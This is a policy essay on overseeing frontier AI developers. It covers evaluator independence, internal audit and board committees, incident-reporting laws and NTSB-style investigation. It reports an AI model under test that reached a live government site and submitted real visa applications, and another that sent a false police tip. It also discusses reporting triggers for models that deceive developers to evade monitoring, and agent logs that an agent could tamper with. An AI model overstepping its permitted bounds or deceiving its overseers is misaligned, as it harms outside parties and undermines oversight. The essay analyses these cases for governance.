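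The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the government can identify a lenient IVO before a disaster. In the earlier example, the auditor gained $13 million from leniency because the chance of exposure was 2%. If a regulator rechecked enough of its work to raise that chance to 20%, the expected penalty would be $20 million and the auditor would earn more by being honest. A licensing law therefore needs a regulator with the skill to repeat some of the IVOs' work. Congress could also keep the licences but take away the developer's right to choose its IVO, which would preserve private expertise but weaken the competition that supporters value.

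### Banning other business

After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from selling safety tools to a company it evaluates, owning its shares or entering a joint venture with it. The rule could also require a waiting period before the evaluator's staff take jobs at that company. Some organisations already have partial rules. Apollo Research, for instance, excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

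The objection to such a ban is that it would shrink a pool of evaluators that is already too small, since the companies that make the best tools for studying models want to sell them to developers. But a ban could still let them do so. Goodfire could keep helping OpenAI debug its models, and OpenAI would need someone else for the assessment it presents to the public. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer have a more serious drawback, because evaluation is a less attractive career if it closes off the best-paid jobs in the field. Six months or a year might be enough to stop an evaluator from negotiating a job while writing a report.

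### A right to publish

A law could give evaluators the right to publish their findings and limit redactions to listed categories. Anthropic's terms with METR show that a developer can accept most of these conditions.

The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several of them, but evaluators can reduce the risk. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. According to Clubic, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

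The November reviews raise the harder problem of evidence that is both important and dangerous to publish. A right to publish conclusions does not solve it. The best available answer is probably to send the full version to someone outside the company who can keep it confidential, such as a government official with technical staff. That person could confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion and overrule redactions that protect only the company's image. The FRONTIER Act would let an official review redactions, but only after another official complains. Automatic review would be better, because an official who has not seen the missing passages is unlikely to know there is something to complain about.

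### Protecting people who test or talk in good faith

Most people who find flaws in AI products have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, and the developer's terms of service may forbid their tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise to protect researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one from losing their accounts.

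Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop a company from suing them. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen, because the tester does not break into a computer.

Developers object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can address most of this concern by judging testers on their conduct, for example whether they avoided harming others, kept dangerous output private and promptly told the developer what they found. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder because the developer must often act before it knows who made a suspicious request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, but this would help people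 with the right affiliations more than talented outsiders.

Embedded evaluators need different protection. Their contracts already allow them to test, but a company could still sue over an alleged breach of confidentiality or refuse to renew the agreement. The open letter's signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A law could fairly easily protect against retaliatory lawsuits by requiring the company to show real damage from a leak before its case could proceed.

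Employees who talk to evaluators are more exposed than either group. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who take warnings about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but that list does not include outside evaluators. Legislators could add licensed or embedded evaluators, who have already signed confidentiality agreements, because information shared with them is much less likely to spread than information leaked to the press. Companies would want an exception for trade secrets unrelated to safety. They would first try to include model architecture, so legislators would have to specify who settles disputes over what the exception covers.

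## Internal audit and the audit committee of the board

An embedded evaluator sees only what its agreement covers and leaves when the agreement ends. Internal auditors are employees, so they can follow a problem for years and read records that a company would never show to an outsider. But they are checking the company that pays their salaries. Older industries deal with this conflict by having internal auditors report to independent directors, and the White House Accord calls for frontier developers to do the same.

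### The three-lines model

Most listed companies divide the work of managing risk between three groups of staff, which auditors call the three lines. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applies the model to AI companies:

1. The first line is the staff who do the work and run its controls, such as engineers who must get a safety officer's approval before they start a training run.
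2. The second line is the staff who oversee risk. They write the approval rules, advise the engineers and challenge them when something looks wrong.
3. The third line is internal audit, which checks both of the other groups and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Risk staff can't do the auditors' job because they helped to design the controls, and they usually report to the same executives as the engineers. Those executives can also reorganise or disband risk teams, normally without asking the board. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It is much harder for executives to reorganise or disband internal audit if the audit committee hires its head, sets its budget and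 has to approve any dismissal.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" for any check a company makes of its own models. Under Schuett's stricter definition, a red team of employees that reports to the head of research is not internal audit, however good its work is.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, since well-run companies may be more likely to have both good auditors and good controls. Banks also had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. The same could easily happen at an AI company where researchers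 have the most status.

### One finding from audit plan to follow-up

Suppose a developer requires a safety officer to approve every high-risk training run before it starts. Last year, 20 of its 400 high-risk runs had no approval, and nobody in management knows this.

The head of internal audit lists the company's most serious risks and the controls meant to prevent each one, then proposes which controls to check over the next year. The board or its committee approves the plan. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes an example plan with 100 days for auditing the company's tests for dangerous cyber abilities, 100 for its safety classifiers and 80 for its incident response. The invented company's plan includes a check of the approval rule.

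Her team then needs a complete list of the runs, so it compares the official register with the computing cluster's usage records. A sample drawn from the register alone would miss any run that nobody registered.

Next, the auditors check whether the rule is well designed, for example whether the safety officer has enough information and authority to refuse a run. Then they check whether people follow it by picking 40 of the 400 runs at random and looking for an approval dated before each run began.

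On average, a sample of 40 will contain two of the 20 unapproved runs, but it might contain none. The first unapproved run has a 360 in 400 chance of being among the 360 runs that the auditors did not pick. If it is, the next has a 359 in 399 chance, and so on for all 20:

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (341/381) ≈ 0.115.

The auditors therefore have about an 11.5% chance of missing the problem completely. With 55 runs instead of 40, the chance would fall to just below 5%. They could also write a program to check all 400, which would remove the sampling error but would not show whether the officer had read anything before approving.

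Suppose the sample contains two unapproved runs. The auditors then check all 400 runs, find 18 more without approval, and ask why the approvals were missing. They learn that 17 of the 20 were restarts after a crash. The engineers had assumed the original approval still applied, although some had changed the training tasks before restarting.

The report gives the finding, a severity rating, the possible harm and a recommendation. Managers must reply in writing with a fix, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. If they disagree instead, perhaps because they consider restarts harmless, the committee sees both arguments, so managers can't quietly ignore the finding.

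At the committee's meeting, the directors ask whether any of the 20 runs produced a model that is now in use, and why the risk staff had not noticed. They must decide whether management's answer is good enough and insist on a better one if it isn't, but they do not have to design the repair.

Two months later, the engineers report that the scheduling software now blocks any run without a current approval. Before closing the finding, the auditors try to start an unapproved run and check who can switch the block off. These checks give better evidence than a second sample would. If 40 new runs showed no failures, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 7%, whereas an automatic block should treat every run the same way until somebody changes it.

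### Design choices at an AI company

Gomez and colleagues examine four choices a developer has to make when it sets up internal audit. Their paper draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries because there was little internal audit practice at frontier developers to study.

The first decision is what to audit. Auditors can examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, meaning who makes decisions and on what information. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Audits of governance cost less and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left a known vulnerability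 unpatched. Outside testers already concentrate on models, so a new audit unit would probably add most by starting with systems and governance.

A company also has to decide who does its internal audits. Its own employees know the organisation and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to receive sensitive data and may be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is for an employee to head internal audit and bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

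Auditors hired from an AI company's own safety teams may be the only people who understand the controls, but they may also have built them. A waiting period before they can audit their former team reduces this conflict of interest, but it also keeps the best-informed people away from the most important audits.

Auditors in other industries usually review high-risk areas once a year. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, so it could quadruple between annual audits. Auditing everything quarterly would take engineers and safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for a few fast-moving areas, and automated checks for controls that leave a digital record. They also describe reviews of six to eight weeks for unforeseen problems, such as a release that went ahead without safety approval.

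The last and most sensitive choice is how much access to give auditors. Under professional standards, internal auditors should see everything they need, but an auditor who can copy a frontier model's weights is a security risk. The paper proposes secure rooms, time limits and recorded sessions. Many audits would not need the weights. For example, an auditor checking whether someone could have copied them mostly needs the access logs and security settings. If a company withholds important evidence, the auditors should give only "limited assurance", a weaker form of opinion, and explain what they could not check.

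No American law requires a frontier developer to have an internal audit unit for model safety. In the EU, the Code of Practice commits its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit is one way to meet this commitment, but the Code leaves the method to the company.

### The model in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

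Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Three of its sections offer a model for AI oversight, although they apply to the accounts of listed companies, not the safety of their products.

| Section | What a listed company must do | Possible equivalent for model safety |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, takes confidential complaints from staff and can hire its own advisers | A safety committee with the same powers over outside evaluators |
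| 404 | Assess its financial controls every year; at larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them | A yearly statement on whether safety controls worked, with an outside opinion |
| 407 | Disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why | Disclose whether the committee includes someone who can judge technical evidence about frontier models |

Under section 301, an independent director cannot take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it, but can own its shares. Allowing share ownership makes sense for overseeing accounting, because shareholders want honest accounts, but less sense for deciding whether to delay a model, because a delay could cost a director with $20 million in shares a lot of money. A safety committee would therefore need a stricter rule, such as a cap on shareholdings.

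Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make it subject to all three sections, though newly listed companies get some time to comply. Its audit committee would then be legally required to oversee the accounts, but not to find out whether a monitor had been switched off during training, unless the failure was serious enough to affect the company's finances.

### Whether independent and expert committees help

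Researchers have studied audit committees for decades, mostly by comparing companies. April Klein's *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002) found that companies with more independent audit committees reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that often indicate manipulated profits. The difference was largest when companies with a minority of independent members on the committee were compared with all others. This suggests that adding the first few independent members may matter more than adding the last one.

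In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters compared 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. They report that corrections were less common where the audit committee was independent, met often and included a financial expert. The study does not prove that the committees caused the better reporting, since honest managers may be more willing to accept strict directors. Enron's accounts were fraudulent even though an accounting professor chaired its audit committee.

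The evidence on section 404 is stronger because the law at first exempted companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, which created something close to an experiment. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used this cut-off to compare otherwise similar companies. Compliance made reported profits more conservative, but it imposed costs and on balance lowered the market value of small companies. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, put the average cost for companies that also needed the outside auditor's opinion at about $2.3 million a year, down from $2.9 million before the rules were relaxed in 2007.

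A cost of that size would hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. It is harder to tell whether the benefits carry over. A company that publishes false accounts may eventually have to correct them, so researchers can count the failures and see which committees did better. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare, and frontier developers too few, for anyone to repeat Iliev's study on safety committees, although researchers could still compare how quickly companies fix the flaws their auditors find.

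### What the developers have now

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal powers. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can approve or block the release of new models, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. Delaware's attorney general made the committee's authority to halt a release a condition of accepting OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so that authority does not rest on company policy alone.

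Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, bringing unusual technical knowledge. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is also a sensible way to judge any committee that meets in private.

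Anthropic relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of Anthropic's board. But according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and few outsiders understand shareholders' powers to override it. Trustees who need reappointment every year have a reason to avoid conflict, though how strong a reason depends on who reappoints them.

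Alphabet owns Google, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, owns xAI, and Meta's main business is social media, so the boards in charge also deal with advertising, phones or rockets. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance to settle a lawsuit by shareholders over its antitrust troubles. Meta's board has had a privacy committee since a settlement with the FTC. Neither company set up its committee to oversee frontier models.

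A study by the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much of this appears in the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These are their scores for the six companies that later signed the Accord:

| Company | Risk committee of the board | Further oversight body outside the board | Internal audit |
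|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

Among the other six companies, the South Korean company Naver also scored 90% for its board committee, and Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%. Microsoft's framework refers to independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors would judge how well risk controls work or only whether staff followed procedure.

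The scores measure what the frameworks contained in late 2025. A company might have a good audit department that its framework does not mention, or promise one and never create it. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement. Still, OpenAI's two scores point to a weakness. A committee that has the power to stop a release but no auditors of its own depends on reports from the managers whose decisions it is supposed to review.

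Governance was also the area where companies could improve most by copying their peers. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The gap was smaller for technical subjects such as risk analysis, where even the best companies did badly. Companies already know how to set up an audit committee, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain why most have not done it.

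### The deadlines under the Accord

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not name the members of any new committee.

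Under these dates, the auditors could arrive a month before there are standards to audit against, and the committee could first meet on the day the standards are due. The auditors could use that month to list the existing controls and plan their work, but the committee would probably have few findings to discuss at its first meeting.

A second ambiguity is where the committees will sit. The news agency Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) describes committees "within or alongside" the boards. A committee of directors can use the board's legal powers to demand documents or replace an executive. A panel alongside the board has only the powers the company gives it, which the company may be able to take back.

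### What a permanent checker inside the company adds

Internal auditors can examine a model while only the company is using it, a stage that Gomez and colleagues describe as largely outside current external checks. The auditors could check whether the internal version has the same monitoring as the version customers will get.

Internal auditors can also notice trouble before an accident. An auditor who reads a year of minor incident records might see that the same monitor has failed six times and that managers have extended the repair deadline each time. Auditors can also check old decisions. AISI admitted after its July incident that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had been slow to reconsider. A rule that risk acceptances expire after six months unless renewed, with an auditor checking the renewals, might have forced that review in time.

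The third advantage is that staff can raise concerns without going through management. Schuett suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a problem could go to someone who reports to the directors. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's staff could report violations anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer would go to the board. But that officer also approved decisions to train and release models, so he or she might be a worse judge of complaints about them than a head of internal audit, who has no part in those decisions.

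Internal audit depends on auditors who are willing to upset their colleagues. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. A meeting between the head of audit and the committee, without executives present, is a simple way to make capture harder.

### Objections and replies

A fair criticism is that most directors do not understand frontier AI. They meet a few times a year and read summaries written by others, and a confident chief scientist could talk them out of a serious finding. A disclosure rule like section 407 and money for the committee to hire its own advisers would help. Christiano's appointment shows that a qualified person may be willing to serve. But one expert is not enough if the other directors defer to him, and few people have both the knowledge and no stake in a developer.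 Directors can also ask some questions without expertise, such as why a repair is six months late.

Another difficulty is that directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a model might harm. They can often lawfully approve a risky release if it is likely to be profitable. However, courts expect them to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

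Some developers have also changed their directors' duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission, and OpenAI's committee answers to a nonprofit board. These duties allow directors to put safety first, but members of the public cannot sue if they don't. A committee is therefore a weak substitute for a regulator when the risks fall mostly on outsiders.

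Internal audit can also turn into paperwork. Staff learn to produce the documents auditors want, while the real work continues as before. At the invented company, the safety officer could approve all 400 runs in an afternoon and every sample would still pass the audit. Auditors can guard against this by testing what happens in practice, for example by slipping a deliberately unsafe proposal into the queue to see whether the officer rejects it. Gomez and colleagues point to audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production, which found that workers were not following written procedures.

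The objection about founders is the hardest to answer. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet. Directors who displease a controlling shareholder can lose their seats. A chief executive may not need formal control to prevail over the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who held no controlling stake. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

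Meta's privacy committee is the most relevant attempt to solve this problem. In 2019 the FTC fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion and required an independent committee to oversee privacy. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and Zuckerberg can't dismiss them on his own because removal takes a supermajority of the board. An outside assessor reports to the committee. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order, citing gaps the assessor had found. Meta denied the accusation. The committee evidently did not prevent every problem, but the assessor's findings did reach the regulator.

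Yoshino and Lemos propose similar protections at AI companies: funding that the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, dismissal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, so they are recommending a version of their own institution. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Meta has also accepted more than 200 of the board's decisions as binding, but all of them were about whether to keep or remove content. Holding back a flagship model could cost a developer billions of dollars, and no company has yet given an independent body power over such decisions that neither the company's founder nor its shareholders can revoke.

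## Incident reporting and external investigation

An audit committee can order an inquiry into its own company, but it usually has no duty to share the result. Other developers with the same faulty monitor may each discover the fault through an accident of their own. Incident reporting and external investigation can bring that information outside the company. Developers report incidents to an authority, and external investigators then find the cause, which takes longer, costs more and requires stronger legal powers than reporting.

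In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one on a live government website. The department processed none of the applications. A report could include all of these facts without explaining why a model under test could reach a government website, or why it was still submitting applications in August after sending the first ones in May.

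### What developers must report, and how quickly

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of model weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone; a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; police or a public safety agency if urgent |
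| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A list similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
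| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Catastrophic harm; unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; a model deceiving its developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement if urgent |

The European deadlines distinguish most finely between types of incident. A company that has signed the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code comes closest to combining reporting with investigation because it also requires a root cause analysis, but the company does that analysis itself.

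In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops that condition, and three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, according to the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill also sets a shorter reporting deadline than its predecessor, the Great American AI Act draft, which gave companies 15 days to report, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

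The deception trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests is reasonable, because red teams often provoke deception and the authorities would otherwise receive too many reports. But the developer is the first to decide whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

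The FRONTIER Act may also have a drafting error. It requires the developer to tell the Under Secretary about an incident within 72 hours, "except as provided" in the clause on imminent danger, which requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours. Read literally, this exception would mean the developer does not have to tell the Under Secretary about the most urgent incidents at all. Congress could fix this by requiring both reports.

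### Delays before the deadline starts

Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. On 18 July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Anthropic told the police in early October. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired around 1 October and a 15-day deadline around 13 October. The 12 days between those deadlines matter much less than the ten weeks Anthropic took to notice the incident.

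The same article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. The writer's company sells security services, so he has an interest in alarming readers, but the Hoefer article gives a similar timeline for the Philadelphia case.

A law could start the reporting period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. If the period started at actual discovery, a developer with poor monitoring would get more time than one with good monitoring. But regulators and companies would argue over when the incident should have been noticed, and settling that would require the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to precede. A simpler rule would require developers to review their agents' logs within a fixed period, such as a week, and count anything visible in the logs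 as known from then on.

Trahan's unpublished rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would be a useful addition to require companies to report incidents they should have known about and to report near misses, which the July text leaves out.

### Why near misses matter, and why they are hard to define

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-200 chance of causing serious harm each time it leaves its permitted bounds, and this has happened 40 times across developers. The chance that none of these events caused serious harm is (199/200)⁴⁰, or about 82%. A register of near misses would then have 40 entries, but a register limited to harmful events would probably be empty, and officials might conclude from it that the controls work.

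Collecting data on near misses is not enough, though. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Data on earlier near misses there already existed, but nobody had acted on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, later found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

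The vocabulary for AI incidents is unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST (the government's standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which deals with cybersecurity) proposed different definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define a "control incident" as significant, uninstructed action by an agent that breaches the limits set by its operator, whether or not it affects anyone outside. They define a near miss as an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The visa applications would therefore be a near miss under the 2025 definition and an incident under the federal definitions, so totals collected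 under the two could not be compared.

The federal definition suits oversight of developers better because it covers control failures whether or not they cause harm, which often depends on luck. However, it doesn't count an agent's behaviour as a control incident if a hacker's hidden instructions caused it, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. A company may not know whether there were hidden instructions until it has investigated, so it would be safer to require a report of any serious breach of bounds and classify the cause afterwards.

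The practices are voluntary. The agencies want companies to share control incidents and near misses with the NSA and CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's Super Intelligence Force went further that month and told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to do so. However, a task force announcement does not create a legal penalty for failing to disclose.

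### Who should see a report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents, including near misses, to government, other developers and independent experts. Only the government would see commercially sensitive details such as a model's architecture and training methods. Developers would receive other companies' safety information only if they contributed their own.

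This reciprocity rule gives companies a reason to take part and stops them from benefiting without contributing. But a careless developer that stays out may be the one that most needs the warnings. For urgent flaws, warning everyone and punishing non-reporters some other way would make sense. Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, because a description of how a company aligns its models can reveal how it trains them.

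Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a narrower agreement, made through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how much they use it. Because the exchange is private, regulators and the public learn what is shared only if a member chooses to tell them.

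### How the NTSB investigates an accident

Most proposals for investigating AI incidents take the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their model. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board does not regulate airlines or punish anyone, so it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 for that reason. Its investigation of the Washington collision shows how the procedure works.

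The board keeps a team of specialists on call and sent them to the site within hours. Its investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes over if the attorney general concludes that someone may have caused the accident deliberately.

The investigators then secure the evidence. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody, and the board can subpoena anything people refuse to hand over. In Washington, divers recovered the flight recorders from the Potomac River within days.

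The NTSB can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it invites organisations with technical knowledge to become "parties" to the investigation. In this case, they included the Army, the airline, the air traffic controllers' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Parties supply specialists, who work in groups under NTSB leaders and help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part.

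The arrangement gives the board the knowledge of the people who built and operated the equipment, but all of these organisations may have something to hide. The NTSB's main sanction is exclusion. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information before investigators could check it. (Tesla said it had withdrawn.)

After about a month, the board usually publishes a preliminary report that gives facts but no cause. It later opens a public file of interviews, data and technical reports, and in major cases it holds a hearing with sworn witnesses. Parties can propose conclusions, but only NTSB staff write the analysis. The members then vote in public on the "probable cause". In January 2026, a year after the collision, they mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path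 and for failing to act on the warning signs.

The investigation ended with 50 recommendations, which are not binding. The FAA must reply to the NTSB within 90 days, but it can reject them. The NTSB had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them, but the FAA never required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The House and Senate agreed in principle to require it only after 67 people died, and they were still negotiating how the rule would apply to military aircraft, WPXI's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports.

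Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Courts have generally allowed the underlying facts as evidence, so the victims' families can still sue and use the flight data, but they have to prove fault themselves.

### Two boards with weaker foundations

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 and modeled it on the NTSB. The board investigates explosions and toxic releases and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. It didn't start work until 1998, and for its first two decades it had no reporting rule of its own, so it often learned of accidents from the news or other agencies. In 2020, after a court ordered it to, the board adopted a rule that requires companies to report serious releases within eight hours.

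Companies have also contested the Chemical Safety Board's authority. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, resisted the board's subpoenas, arguing that the board had no power to investigate an offshore rig. The board won in court, but it did not publish its last findings until 2016. A law creating an AI board would therefore have to state clearly that the board's authority covers models in training, models in internal use and tests run by contractors. The Chemical Safety Board's small size also makes it vulnerable to closure. President Trump proposed closing it in his first-term budgets and again in his budget for 2026. Congress kept it open in the first term, and its survival depends on the yearly budget.

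The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 and placed it in the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were officials and private-sector experts who had other jobs, and it had no subpoena power. It completed three reviews. The most important concerned Chinese hackers who used a key to forge access to Microsoft accounts and read the email of senior US officials in 2023. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also pressed Microsoft about its public explanation of how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft corrected it.

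A board without compulsory powers can produce a tough report, at least when the company cooperates. Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal to the government. But in January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. Congress had never established the board in law, so the administration didn't need congressional consent to dismiss them.

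### The evidence an AI investigator would need

Engineers can repair an AI system within minutes and erase the cause of the failure in the process, whereas a physical accident leaves wreckage to examine. An investigator would therefore need the company to preserve several kinds of evidence that it might otherwise lose.

| Evidence | What it can show | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
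| Agent logs, including written reasoning | What the model did, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down | Routine deletion, or tampering by the agent |
| The exact model and earlier checkpoints | Whether the behaviour recurs, and when in training it appeared | The company deletes old versions to save space |
| Prompts, tools and network settings | Whether faulty instructions or an open connection contributed | Engineers fix the fault without recording it |
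| Logs from the systems the agent reached | What actually happened to the victim | The victim deletes them before learning of the incident |
| Staff messages and interviews | Who saw the warnings and what they decided | Messages disappear, and staff are afraid to talk |

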